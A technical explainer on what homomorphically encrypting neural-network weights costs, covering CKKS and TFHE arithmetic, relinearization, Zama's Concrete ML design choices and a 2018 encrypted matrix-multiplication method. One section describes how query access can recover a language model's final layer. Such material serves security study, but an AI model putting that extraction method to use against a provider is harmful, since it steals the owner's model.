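# The Cost of Running a Neural Network with Homomorphically Encrypted Weights

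## What changes when the weights are encrypted

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. A computer adds and multiplies encrypted values, called ciphertexts, and the holder of the secret key decrypts the result. The answer is the same as ordinary arithmetic would have given, sometimes with a small error. In machine learning, researchers have mostly used the technique to protect the people who send queries. For example, a hospital encrypts a patient's record, a company's server runs its model on the ciphertext, and only the hospital can read the prediction. The same technique can also hide the model by encrypting its weights.

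A neural network consists of a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions, plus a long list of numbers set by training, called weights. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model, change it or pass it on. The party that trained the model (the weight owner) faces this risk whenever the model runs on a machine controlled by someone else (the host), such as a cloud provider or a customer with the model on a phone. An ordinary processor must load a weight in readable form to multiply by it, and a host that controls the processor can copy what it loads.

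Other defenses restrict access to the weights but leave them readable. A trusted execution environment is an isolated region of a processor that outsiders cannot inspect, but the model inside it still runs on unencrypted weights, as the security company Irregular explains. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strict partitions and one-way data links, designed to withstand theft by nation states. With homomorphic encryption, the host never has a readable copy. But in a 2025 paper on confidential inference, Anthropic judged that the technique was not yet mature enough for the scale and performance AI inference needs, so running a model still required decrypting its weights in full.

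The obstacle is computational overhead, much of which comes with any use of homomorphic encryption. The rest arises because multiplications that used to have one encrypted factor now have two.

### Who encrypts and who holds the key

Intoci, Sav and colleagues (2023), in *slytHErin*, built a software framework that covers all three ways of dividing the secrets between the two sides.

*Encrypted data, plaintext model.* The client encrypts its query under its own key and sends it to the weight owner, who is also the host. The owner applies the unencrypted weights to the encrypted query and returns an encrypted prediction, which the client decrypts. The weights don't need encryption because they never leave their owner. Nearly all published systems work this way. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) describes private inference for large language models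 as multiplying cleartext weight matrices by encrypted user data.

*Plaintext data, encrypted model.* The weight owner encrypts the weights under its own key and sends them to the client, who hosts the model and runs it on readable data. The client can't read the resulting prediction because only the owner has the key. To have the prediction decrypted without revealing it to the owner, Intoci and colleagues use what they call oblivious decryption. The client masks the result with an encryption of zero under a throwaway key, the owner removes its own layer of encryption and sees only masked values, and the client then removes the mask. They suggest this arrangement for customers who want to try a model before buying it, and for models on phones and smartwatches.

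When both the weights and the query are encrypted, the client must encrypt its query under the key that protects the weights, because two ciphertexts can be multiplied in the ordinary way only if the same secret key decrypts both. A single owner who held that secret key could collude with the host to read the query. Intoci and colleagues therefore assume that a group of organizations trained the model together. The organizations publish one collective key, and each keeps a share of the matching secret key. One member computes the encrypted prediction. All the members then jointly convert it to the client's key, and the client decrypts it. The weights and the query stay secret as long as at least one member refuses to take part in an improper decryption.

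All of this assumes that the parties are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can. That is a strong assumption for weight protection, because in oblivious decryption the owner cannot see what it is decrypting. A client that broke the protocol could mask an encrypted weight instead of a prediction, and the owner would decrypt it without noticing.

### A CKKS ciphertext

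Most recent systems for encrypted inference use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* (Cheon, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the scheme, which is named after its inventors' initials.

CKKS works on polynomials. Fix a ring degree N, a power of two such as 2¹⁶, and a large integer q, the modulus. Every object in the scheme is then a polynomial with N integer coefficients, each taken modulo q. Polynomials multiply under the rule Xᴺ = −1, so a product again has N coefficients. The secret key s is a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. A ciphertext for the message m is a pair of polynomials (a, b) with

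a·s + b ≈ m (mod q).

To encrypt m, the key holder draws a at random and sets b = m + e − a·s, where e is a polynomial of small random errors. To decrypt, the key holder computes b + a·s. The pair looks like random noise to anyone without s, provided that a standard problem about polynomials with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. The error never goes away, but Cheon and colleagues treat it as one more rounding error, like those in floating-point arithmetic, which is why the formula has ≈ instead of an equals sign.

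The message m encodes a vector of N/2 numbers, each in its own slot, and one addition or multiplication of ciphertexts acts on all slots at once. With N = 2¹⁶, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, which *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) fills with a 128 × 256 block of a matrix.

Encoding multiplies every number by a scale Δ and rounds the result. The product of two encoded numbers then has scale Δ², so the host rescales it, dividing the ciphertext by about Δ to bring the scale back to about Δ. Rescaling also shrinks the modulus from q to about q/Δ. Since the modulus is finite, a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications, and the number remaining is its level. The parameter set that Rho and colleagues use has a multiplicative depth of nine. Once those nine levels are used up, the host must bootstrap, which refreshes the ciphertext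 so that the calculation can continue. Bootstrapping takes more than a hundred times as long as multiplying two ciphertexts.

Numbers in different slots can't be combined directly, so to add the number in slot 5 to the number in slot 1, the host first rotates the vector. It replaces X by a suitable power of X in both polynomials, which moves the slots around but leaves a ciphertext that can be decrypted only with an altered version of s. The host then performs a key switch, which converts the ciphertext back to one that s can decrypt. For this it uses an encryption of the altered key under s, which it holds from the start, and it learns neither key. Key switches are slow because they involve further polynomial products with longer coefficients, and because the switching keys are so large that the processor often has to wait for memory. Bae and colleagues observe that key switches often take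 up most of the running time in the usual methods for encrypted linear algebra.

### One encrypted factor, then two

Take the cheap case. The host has a readable weight polynomial w and an encrypted activation (a, b), where an activation is a number that one layer of the network passes to the next. The host multiplies both halves by w:

w·(a, b) = (w·a, w·b).

The result decrypts correctly because (w·a)·s + w·b = w·(a·s + b) ≈ w·m. The host computes two polynomial products, w·a and w·b, and then rescales. The ciphertext still has two parts, and the host uses no keys. If the weight is encrypted and the input is readable, the weight and input swap places in the formula and the amount of computation is the same.

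Now let both be encrypted, the weight as (a₁, b₁) and the activation as (a₂, b₂). The product of the two messages is

(a₁·s + b₁)·(a₂·s + b₂) = a₁a₂·s² + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)·s + b₁b₂.

The host does not know s, but it can compute the three coefficients, d₂ = a₁a₂, d₁ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and d₀ = b₁b₂. Computing them directly takes four polynomial products. Karatsuba's trick, a shortcut for multiplying sums, saves one product because d₁ also equals (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂) − d₂ − d₀. That leaves three products and a few additions, which take little compute.

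The triple (d₀, d₁, d₂) is a valid encryption of the product, but its third part is a problem. *Optimizing relinearization in circuits for homomorphic encryption* (2017) describes how ciphertexts lengthen with every multiplication, and how multiplying longer ciphertexts requires more computation. *Multi-Input Ciphertext Multiplication for Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives the general expansion, in which a product of n ciphertexts contains every power of s up to sⁿ. Multiplying a two-part ciphertext by ten fresh weight ciphertexts in a row would produce a ciphertext with twelve parts.

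Relinearization brings the triple back to a pair. It is a key switch from s² to s, and it uses an evaluation key that the key holder made beforehand and gave to the host:

(a′, b′), with b′ = −a′·s + e′ + P·s² (mod P·q).

This is in effect an encryption of s² scaled by an extra integer P. The host multiplies d₂ by a′ and by b′, divides both results by P, rounds, and adds them to d₁ and d₀. The added terms decrypt to d₂·s² plus an error of about d₂·e′/P. The coefficients of d₂ can be as large as q, so without P the error d₂·e′ would make the message unrecoverable. P therefore has to be roughly the same size as q, which makes the coefficients in this step about twice as long. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) presents another way to limit the error, which splits d₂ into small digits and multiplies each digit by its own encryption of a scaled s², requiring more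 products but with smaller numbers.

Encrypting the weights raises the number of polynomial products in a single multiplication from two to three or four, plus at least two more inside the key switch, which works at a larger modulus. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) says that homomorphic multiplication, together with the key switching and modulus management that follow it, often dominates such computations. On one GPU, Rho and colleagues measured 0.1 milliseconds for multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext and 0.6 milliseconds for multiplying two ciphertexts.

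Multiplying by an encrypted weight uses up a level, just as multiplying by a plaintext weight does, so encrypting the weights does not by itself make the calculation deeper or require more bootstrapping. How much this helps depends on the share of the running time spent on computation with the weights. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fiona*, examined four published timing profiles of networks with plaintext weights and found that this share was between 51 and 68 percent. In one of the four, a 32-layer image classifier, computation with the weights took 51.6 percent of the time and bootstrapping took 45.3 percent. If the weight products in that network took twice as long and nothing else changed, the whole run would take about one and a half times as long.

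### A dot product counted both ways

Neural networks rarely need a lone product. They need sums of products, and there the host can avoid most of the key switches.

Suppose k ciphertexts x₁, …, xₖ hold packed activations, and w₁, …, wₖ are the corresponding packed weight vectors. The host computes w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ slot by slot, so each slot holds its own dot product of length k. With plaintext weights, this takes 2k polynomial products and no key switches. With encrypted weights, it takes 4k polynomial products (3k with Karatsuba's trick) and k key switches if the host relinearizes after every multiplication.

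It does not have to relinearize every time. Triples add part by part:

Σ(d₂·s² + d₁·s + d₀) = (Σd₂)·s² + (Σd₁)·s + (Σd₀).

The host can keep all k products in three parts, add them, and relinearize the sum once, because the evaluation key works on Σd₂ just as it would on each d₂ separately. The table leaves out the polynomial products inside the key switches.

| Method | Polynomial products | Key switches | With k = 64 |
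|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext weights | 2k | 0 | 128 products, 0 switches |
| Encrypted weights, relinearizing each product | 4k, or 3k with Karatsuba | k | 256 or 192 products, 64 switches |
| Encrypted weights, adding first | 4k, or 3k with Karatsuba | 1 | 256 or 192 products, 1 switch |

According to *Optimizing relinearization*, earlier work relinearized after every multiplication. *Lancelot* (2024), a system for training models jointly on encrypted updates, uses the deferred version under the name lazy relinearization. Deferring adds little overhead. Each addition handles three polynomials instead of two, and the running total takes 50% more memory. But the host must relinearize before the next multiplication, because multiplying a three-part ciphertext by a two-part one directly already takes six polynomial products.

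For long sums, relinearization therefore adds almost no work, and encrypted weights take twice the work of plaintext weights, or one and a half times with Karatsuba's trick. This is the favorable end of the range, because it assumes that the numbers to be added lie in matching slots of different ciphertexts. If they lie in different slots of the same ciphertext, the host must rotate before it can add, and every rotation needs its own key switch. Encrypted activations need rotations even when the weights are plaintext, so in many real layouts the plaintext-weight baseline is well above zero key switches.

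The same two-versus-four pattern holds for whole matrices. Bae and colleagues encrypt a matrix column by column, collect the a-parts of the ciphertexts in a matrix A and the b-parts in a matrix B, and multiply by a readable matrix U with two ordinary matrix products, A·U and B·U. When both matrices are encrypted and at least as large as the ring degree, their method takes four ordinary matrix products, three encrypted transpositions (which turn columns into rows), and N key switches for relinearization. For N × N matrices, deferring relinearization in this way leaves only one per column of the answer.

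Counts like these slightly understate the extra work that encrypted weights require, because they compare against plaintext weights that have not been prepared in advance. A host that can read the weights can prepare them before any query arrives. Bae and colleagues do this with a known matrix and reduce the work per query to a single matrix product. Peng and colleagues change many of the weights to −1, 0 or +1 times a common factor, so that for those weights the server adds, subtracts or skips a ciphertext instead of multiplying it. A sum over 64 ciphertexts then took 0.96 milliseconds instead of 14.16, and on three test networks the method removed between 53 and 80 percent of the plaintext–ciphertext products. The host needs to know which weights are −1, 0 or +1 to do this, so an owner who provides that information reveals those weights.

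### Why readable inputs do not help for long

If the client is the host and its data are readable, the first layer multiplies encrypted weights by plaintext inputs, but in later layers both factors are encrypted.

The network computes h₁ = f(W₁x), h₂ = f(W₂h₁) and so on, where x is the input, each W is a matrix of weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. In the first layer, the host multiplies the encrypted W₁ by the unencrypted x, which takes less computation than multiplying two encrypted values. The result is encrypted under the owner's key, so the host cannot read it and h₁ is encrypted too. From the second layer on, the host must multiply encrypted weights by encrypted activations.

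The owner also couldn't let the host decrypt h₁ during the computation, because that could reveal the weights. In the simplest case, the host sees W₁x before any nonlinear function. If the host sets x to 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, W₁x is a column of W₁. Repeating this for each position would give the host the whole matrix.

A network with L layers of weights needs L layers of plaintext–ciphertext products when only the data are encrypted. When only the weights are encrypted, it needs one such layer and L − 1 layers of ciphertext–ciphertext products, which take more computation. Encrypting the data as well makes all L layers ciphertext–ciphertext, but that changes only one more layer and adds little multiplication work in a deep network.

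Some products have two encrypted factors even when only the data are encrypted. CKKS can only add and multiply, so designers replace f with a polynomial, and evaluating it requires multiplying encrypted activations by themselves. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another in their attention step. The rule also applies to each term of a sum separately. If a readable matrix W has an encrypted correction ΔW, as in the fine-tuned models of Rho and colleagues, the host computes XW with plaintext weights and only XΔW with encrypted ones.

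In *Encrypt What Matters*, Backour, Reyes and colleagues (2026) studied how encryption spreads through a network in the reverse case, where the weights are readable and the client encrypts one region of an image. They call an activation tainted if it depends on at least one encrypted value, and only tainted activations need homomorphic arithmetic. In a convolutional network, which combines neighboring pixels with small filters, the tainted region spreads gradually. With filters k pixels wide, its side length grows by k − 1 at each layer. For a 32 × 32 patch of a 224 × 224 image, they measured an 18-fold speedup over encrypting the whole image, using a smaller version of VGG-11. They predicted no gain for a vision transformer or a fully connected network, because the early layers mix every position with every other.

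If all the weights are encrypted, every output of the first layer is encrypted too, so the encryption does not spread gradually as it did with images. Encrypting only a few weights does not restore the locality that helped there, because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. One encrypted filter makes its entire output map encrypted, and the filters of the next layer normally take all the maps as input. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that encrypts selected neurons and faces this problem. The output of an encrypted neuron is a ciphertext, so either someone decrypts it or the neurons that receive it must also compute on ciphertexts.

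There are two ways to avoid this extra computation. One is to use a model with a single layer of weights, such as linear or logistic regression. The host multiplies its readable input by the encrypted weights, adds the products, and sends the total to the key holder. No later layer has to multiply encrypted values by encrypted weights, which takes more computation. However, this protects the weights poorly if the host gets exact answers and can make unlimited queries. For a linear model, a query of all zeros reveals the constant term, and one further query per input reveals each weight, even though the weights are encrypted. Intoci and colleagues exclude such leaks from their system's guarantee, which is that the client should learn nothing about the model beyond what it can infer from the predictions.

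The other way is to involve the key holder in the middle of the calculation. In the system of Ren and colleagues, the client multiplies the outputs of the encrypted neurons by a random value and sends them to the weight owner, who holds the key. The owner decrypts them without seeing the true numbers and sends them back. The client then removes the random factor and runs the remaining layers on readable values, which avoids further computationally heavy products. But the owner has to be online for every batch of queries, and the client can read the outputs of neurons whose weights were meant to stay secret. How much those outputs reveal depends on how many layers and nonlinear functions lie between the input and the point of decryption.

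## Concrete ML: the case for leaving weights unencrypted

Concrete ML, an open-source Python library from the homomorphic encryption company Zama, runs machine learning models on encrypted user data but leaves the models' weights unencrypted. Zama's blog post *360 Privacy for Machine Learning* gives three reasons for this. If the weights were encrypted, they and the query would be under different owners' keys. Multiplying ciphertexts together would also make the model far slower. And even with encrypted weights, a user who can send unlimited queries may reconstruct the model from its answers.

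Only the argument about speed concerns how much computation encrypted weights add. The other two problems would remain even if encrypted arithmetic were as fast as ordinary arithmetic, but both depend on who owns the model, who hosts it and who sends the queries.

### Different keys for the weights and the query

Zama has in mind a company that encrypts its weights under one key and a user who encrypts her query under another. The host can't multiply these ciphertexts in the ordinary way, and it must return an answer that only the user can decrypt. One solution is multi-key encryption, which allows computation across ciphertexts under different keys. Intoci and colleagues use another, a collective key whose holders must cooperate on every decryption.

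Some arrangements avoid the problem because they need only one key. If the client hosts the encrypted model and runs it on unencrypted data, the only key is the model owner's. A company that rents a cloud server to run its own model on its own data can encrypt both under one key and decrypt the answers itself. It also doesn't have to worry about users copying the model through queries, because only the company reads the answers, and it already has the weights. For that company, Zama's only remaining argument against encrypting the weights is that it makes the model slower to run.

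### Copying a model through its answers

A user can recover all the weights of a linear model with n inputs from n + 1 queries, as the previous section explained. Larger networks are harder to copy, but parts of them can leak in a similar way. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list h of d numbers by a matrix W, which has one row for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The result z = Wh is a list of scores, one per row. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the score lists from different queries all lie in the same d-dimensional space. A user who collects more than d of them can work out d and then recover W up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix.

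In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method to recover the last layer of Ada and Babbage, two older models that OpenAI sold access to, for less than $20 in queries. The attack doesn't extend to the layers below. A user can also train a new model to imitate the collected answers, which copies the behavior without recovering the weights.

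Encrypting the weights stops neither attack, because both use only the decrypted answers. Homomorphic encryption may even help the attacker a little, because it gives designers a reason to return all the scores instead of only the winning label. Finding the winning label takes comparisons or a maximum, which Zama's documentation page *Non-linear operations* lists among the slower operations.

Zama concludes that encrypting the weights does not sufficiently protect the model owner if nobody controls the number of queries. This is correct, but the objection is weaker than it may seem. Encryption would still prevent the host from taking an exact copy of every layer, which would harm the owner much more than an imitation built from the model's answers. The owner can also limit queries if it holds the decryption key, because the user then needs the owner's help to read each prediction. The owner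 loses this control if only the user can decrypt the predictions, as Zama asks. A separate host could then still count the queries, but the owner would have to trust its count. If the user is also the host, only computing time limits the queries.

### Multiplication in TFHE

Zama's claim that products of two ciphertexts are "orders-of-magnitude slower" than products of a ciphertext and an unencrypted constant is exaggerated for CKKS, but much closer to the truth for TFHE (fully homomorphic encryption over the torus), the scheme Concrete ML uses. For CKKS, Rho and colleagues measured a sixfold slowdown on a GPU, and *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Gentry and Lee, 2026) reduces the product of two encrypted matrices to ordinary matrix products and a single key switch.

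A TFHE ciphertext of the kind Concrete ML uses holds one small integer, where a CKKS ciphertext holds thousands of numbers. It consists of n random numbers a₁, …, aₙ and one more number b, chosen so that

b + a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ ≈ Δm (mod q).

Here m is the message, the secret key is the list of bits s₁, …, sₙ, and the scale Δ leaves room for a small error. To multiply m by a known integer w, the host multiplies each of the n + 1 numbers by w. The error also grows by a factor of w, which is why Zama advises developers to use smaller weights when its compiler can't find suitable encryption settings. A matrix product or convolution with known weights is a sum of such products, so it needs only these multiplications and addition.

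Multiplying two of these ciphertexts directly is awkward because the product of their left-hand sides contains sᵢsⱼ for every pair of secret bits, whereas CKKS has only the single term s². Concrete therefore handles nonlinear operations with table lookups, which replace an encrypted number i with an encrypted T[i] from a table T. Each lookup is a bootstrapping. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the TFHE Scheme* explains that bootstrapping in TFHE resets the error and evaluates a table at the same time, but requires a lot of computation compared with addition.

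The host stores the table in the coefficients of a polynomial, then multiplies the polynomial by a power of X that depends on i. This shifts the entry T[i] to the front, where the host can extract it. Because i is encrypted, the host builds up the shift in n steps, one for each secret bit, using encryptions of those bits. Longer tables need larger polynomials to keep the entries apart. According to Zama's *Table Lookups basics*, the number of bits in i affects speed more than anything else. Concrete accepts at most 16 bits.

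A lookup takes one input, and a product has two. The host gets around this with the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

To multiply two encrypted values x and y, Concrete ML computes x + y and x − y, which takes little time, looks up each result in a table of i²/4, rounded down, and subtracts the second lookup from the first. For x = 3 and y = 4, the lookups give 12 (from 49/4) and 0 (from 1/4), and the difference is 12. The rounding errors always cancel because x + y and x − y are either both even or both odd, so both lookups lose the same fraction.

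One multiplication therefore takes two bootstrappings. In *Ciphertext Multiplication*, an older thread on Zama's forum, a developer found this slower than expected and asked for a version without bootstrapping. According to the reply, none existed yet, but Zama would soon add one based on BFV, a scheme that can multiply ciphertexts directly. The current Concrete documentation still lists only two classes of operation, linear ones and those that need lookups.

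A neural network layer of 64 neurons with 64 inputs each needs 64 lookups when the weights are readable, one for each neuron's activation function. With encrypted weights, it needs two more for each of its 4,096 products, or 8,256 in total. The host can't postpone these extra lookups until after the addition, as it can with relinearization in CKKS, because each product needs its own squares.

Encrypted lookup tables would eliminate about half of the lookups. *Hitchhiker's Guide* notes that TFHE allows encrypted tables, so the owner could encrypt a table of each weight's multiples, and the host would get each product from one lookup. The host would still need 4,160 lookups, 65 times as many as with readable weights, and would have to store an encrypted table for every weight. Concrete doesn't offer this option because its tables are always readable.

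*Let's Talk*, a 2026 poster by Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues on Zama's TFHE-rs library, gives a time of 15.1 milliseconds for a 4-bit lookup on a server with two 92-core processors. If the lookups ran one after another at that speed, the example layer would take about one second with readable weights and about two minutes with encrypted ones. Many cores working in parallel would shorten both times. The encrypted case would be somewhat slower than this estimate because sums of two 4-bit numbers need 5-bit tables.

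The gap should be narrower for large integers. On the same server, adding 64-bit integers takes 96.2 milliseconds and multiplying them takes 363. According to Zama's *Integer*, TFHE-rs splits an integer into blocks, which hold two bits each by default, and clears the carries between blocks after every operation. Clearing carries requires lookups, so addition takes longer than a single lookup even though it is linear, and multiplying by an unencrypted number also requires lookups.

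An "orders of magnitude" difference is accurate for the small integers in Concrete ML, because multiplying by unencrypted weights requires no table lookups. It is not a general property of homomorphic encryption.

### A server the owner trusts

Zama instead proposes encrypting only the user's data and running the model on a server that the model's owner trusts. The user doesn't have to trust that server, since it never has her key. The owner keeps the unencrypted weights away from competitors, chooses suitable hardware, and can limit how many queries each user sends. Zama concedes that the protection for the model is "arguably weaker than security implied by cryptography", but expects it to work well because the owner has a strong incentive to guard its own server.

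To demonstrate this, Zama built an online service that classifies the sentiment of short encrypted messages. The client's software turns a message into a list of numbers with BERT, a published transformer, and encrypts the list. The server runs a small classifier on the encrypted list and returns an encrypted result. Generating the keys takes about 8 seconds, once per user, and each message takes about 12 seconds on the server. Only the classifier is secret, because the transformer runs unencrypted on the client's side. This is harmless for BERT but would expose a proprietary model. The service runs on machines belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so Zama has to trust another company with the classifier's unencrypted weights.

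Limiting queries also protects the model less than it would in an ordinary service. The company can count encrypted queries but can't read them, so it can't look for unusual inputs that might reveal an attempt to copy the model.

This alternative works when the owner has a secure machine that users can reach. It does not protect the weights from a host the owner distrusts or from an intruder on the company's own server, which are the threats that encrypted weights are meant to address.

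### The default in 2026

Zama has not changed its approach in the releases and documentation it has published since. In *Inference with encrypted model*, a forum user, Seewoo5, asked whether the model and the input could both be encrypted under the same key, and was told that Concrete ML could not yet multiply two encrypted numbers. Because the question assumed a single key, it avoided the problem of different keys, and the remaining obstacle was this missing feature. Another user, Laser_beam, later asked in *Are model weights not encrypted?* whether this was still the case. Zama replied that weights were not encrypted "for now" and that it was concentrating on securing inference rather than the model.

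The underlying software moved partway toward supporting encrypted weights in January 2023, when Zama's *Announcing Concrete Numpy v0.9* introduced multiplication of two encrypted values, but only in simulated programs that do no real encryption. Zama's later *Concrete ML v1.8* added a faster method for fine-tuning language models, which multiplies an encrypted matrix of user data by a readable matrix of weights. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 tokens (word fragments) took around 70 hours, at an estimated cost of $500 on a network of 100 consumer GPUs. Version 1.9, announced in April 2025, lets models take in and return ciphertexts in the TFHE-rs format, but the weights remain readable. According to Zama's *Concrete ML v1.9* (2025), the conversion can make a model four to five times slower.

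Fine-tuning does involve some private weights, but Concrete ML protects them without encryption. Zama's *Encrypted fine-tuning*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a client that keeps a small set of added weights, called adapters, unencrypted on its own machine. This is the trusted-server idea, with the client as the trusted machine. Remote servers hold the other weights, which can be more than 99 percent of a large model, in readable form and use them to compute on encrypted data.

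Most academic work on CKKS also assumes that the server can read the weights. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) keep the weights in plaintext on the server and describe this as the threat model of most earlier encrypted neural networks. They mention that their system could be extended to encrypted weights but don't consider that case. Peng and colleagues (September 2026) also give the server readable weights, and their speedup depends on this.

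Readable weights are also easier to rearrange. Njungle and colleagues process up to 512 encrypted images together by putting the same part of many images into one ciphertext. The server copies each filter weight into all the matching slots, and it can redo this for any batch size because it can read the weights. Their smaller network, ResNet-20, takes 8.86 seconds per image in a batch of 512 and uses 98.96 GB of memory. If the weights were encrypted, the server would have to rearrange them with slow rotations, or the owner would have to arrange them before encrypting them.

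## Packing two encrypted matrices: the 2018 method of Jiang, Kim, Lauter and Song

A host can rearrange unencrypted weights in memory using almost no extra time or storage. If the weights are encrypted, the host must either rotate them, which takes time, or store extra copies that the owner rearranged before encryption.

### The diagonal method for readable weights

A common way to multiply a readable matrix by an encrypted vector is the diagonal method, which Halevi and Shoup introduced in 2014. The host splits a d × d matrix W into its d diagonals, wrapping around at the edge, and multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the vector x:

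Wx = D₀ ⊙ x + D₁ ⊙ ρ(x) + … + D_{d−1} ⊙ ρ^{d−1}(x).

Here ⊙ multiplies slot by slot, ρ rotates the vector left by one slot, and D_k is the diagonal that starts k places along the first row. Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 7). The diagonals are (1, 4) and (2, 3), so

Wx = (1, 4) ⊙ (5, 7) + (2, 3) ⊙ (7, 5) = (19, 43).

The numbers to be added always lie in matching slots, so the host needs key switches only for the d − 1 rotations of x. The whole product uses one level.

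A refinement called baby-step giant-step reduces the rotations to about 2√d. For a 64 × 64 matrix, the host makes seven short rotations of x, uses them for all eight groups of eight diagonals, and moves the group totals into place with seven long rotations, for a total of 14 rotations instead of 63. The diagonals have to be shifted beforehand to compensate for the long rotations, but shifting readable weights requires no homomorphic operations, as Garimella, Neda and colleagues point out in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025). They found that a feed-forward block of Llama 3 needs 272 rotations this way, compared with 24,579 when the same matrices are packed by rows and each row's products are added up inside a ciphertext.

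The owner can also shift the diagonals and then encrypt them. slytHErin also packs its weights by diagonals. The host makes the same rotations of x as before, and only the products take more computation. But a 64 × 64 matrix now takes up 64 ciphertexts, each of which has thousands of slots and holds a diagonal of only 64 numbers. If x is a whole matrix of inputs, the host also has to repeat the procedure for every column.

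### One matrix in one ciphertext

*Secure Outsourced Matrix Computation and Application to Neural Networks* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to multiply two encrypted d × d matrices, each stored in a single ciphertext. The number of operations grows in proportion to d, whereas the diagonal method needs on the order of d².

Each matrix fills d² slots of its ciphertext, row by row. Entry (i, j) of the product AB is the sum of A_{i,k}·B_{k,j} over all k, so the two entries multiplied in each slot must have the same k. The host aligns the entries in three steps.

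1. It shifts row i of A left by i places and column j of B up by j places, with wraparound. Slot (i, j) now holds A_{i,i+j} and B_{i+j,j}, which match.
2. It makes d − 1 further copies of each matrix. In each new copy, all of A has moved one more column to the left and all of B one more row up, so the numbers still match but k has advanced by one.
3. It multiplies the d pairs slot by slot and adds the results.

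If σ and τ are the shifts in the first step, and φ and ψ move A by one column and B by one row, the formula is

AB = Σ φᵏ(σ(A)) ⊙ ψᵏ(τ(B)), for k = 0 to d − 1.

In a 2 × 2 example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and each ciphertext has four slots.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| As encrypted | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (5, 6, 7, 8) |
| After the first step | (1, 2, 4, 3) | (5, 8, 7, 6) |
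| Second copy | (2, 1, 3, 4) | (7, 6, 5, 8) |

To swap the 3 and the 4 in A, the host has to combine rotations with masks, which are readable vectors of zeros and ones. It masks the original to get (1, 2, 0, 0). It rotates the original left by one, giving (2, 3, 4, 1), and masks that to (0, 0, 4, 0). It rotates the original right by one, giving (4, 1, 2, 3), and masks that to (0, 0, 0, 3). The three pieces add up to (1, 2, 4, 3). For B, the host masks the original to (5, 0, 7, 0), rotates the original by two and masks the result to (0, 8, 0, 6), then adds the two pieces to get (5, 8, 7, 6).

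The second copy of A takes two more rotations, because each row has to wrap around separately. A left rotation of (1, 2, 4, 3) supplies (2, 0, 3, 0) and a right rotation supplies (0, 1, 0, 4). The second copy of B takes one rotation by two slots and no mask, because its rows move as whole blocks. The host then computes

(1, 2, 4, 3) ⊙ (5, 8, 7, 6) + (2, 1, 3, 4) ⊙ (7, 6, 5, 8) = (5, 16, 28, 18) + (14, 6, 15, 32) = (19, 22, 43, 50).

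These are the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50) of AB. The host used six rotations and two ciphertext–ciphertext products.

The method needs d ciphertext–ciphertext products and, with baby-step giant-step shortening the first step, 3d + 5√d rotations. It uses three levels, two for masks and one for the product. For d = 64, it needs 64 products and 232 rotations. Jiang and colleagues timed this case at 9.21 seconds on a four-core laptop. The products took only 1.16 seconds, and the host spent most of the rest moving numbers between slots.

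### Rearranging before encryption

The previous layer's activations are encrypted, so the host has to rearrange them itself. But the owner of the weights can read them, and they don't change between queries, so Jiang and colleagues let the owner compute all d shifted copies of a weight matrix and encrypt each one. This reduces the number of rotations from 3d + 5√d to d + 2√d, or from 232 to 80 for a 64 × 64 matrix, and the product uses one fewer mask level.

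A host with readable weights would also need those 80 rotations if it used this packing, because all of them are applied to the activations. Encrypting the weights adds no rotations if the owner fully prepares them beforehand, but the host must then store d ciphertexts for each matrix instead of one. It also still has to multiply two ciphertexts at each step.

### Handwritten digits with an encrypted model

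Jiang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. A model provider encrypts the weights, a data owner encrypts the images, and a cloud server does the computation. A fourth party, the authority, holds the secret key and decrypts the scores. The authority could also read the weights and images if the cloud passed them on. The researchers knew of no earlier system based on homomorphic encryption that made predictions with both the data and the model encrypted.

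The network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with squaring as the nonlinear function. The cloud processes 64 images together.

| Layer | Ciphertexts holding weights | Time for 64 images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, four 7 × 7 filters | 196 | 5.68 s |
| Squaring | 0 | 0.10 s |
| Fully connected, 256 to 64 | 256 | 20.79 s |
| Squaring | 0 | 0.06 s |
| Fully connected, 64 to 10 | 16 | 1.97 s |

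The whole run took 28.59 seconds, or 0.45 seconds per image. Accuracy was 98.1 percent, the same as without encryption. The batch of encrypted images took up 17.4 MB, or 278 KB per image, and the encrypted model took up 166.4 MB. Encrypting the model took 12.33 seconds, but the provider has to do this only once.

The model has 17,220 weights, which would take up about 52 KB unencrypted at the 24-bit precision used here, so encryption made it more than 3,000 times larger. Much of this increase comes from the packing. The convolution needs no rotations because the provider copies each filter weight into every slot of its own ciphertext. These filter weights are about 1 percent of the total but take up 42 percent of the storage. In the larger fully connected layer, the provider splits the matrix into four 64 × 64 blocks and encrypts 64 shifted copies of each.

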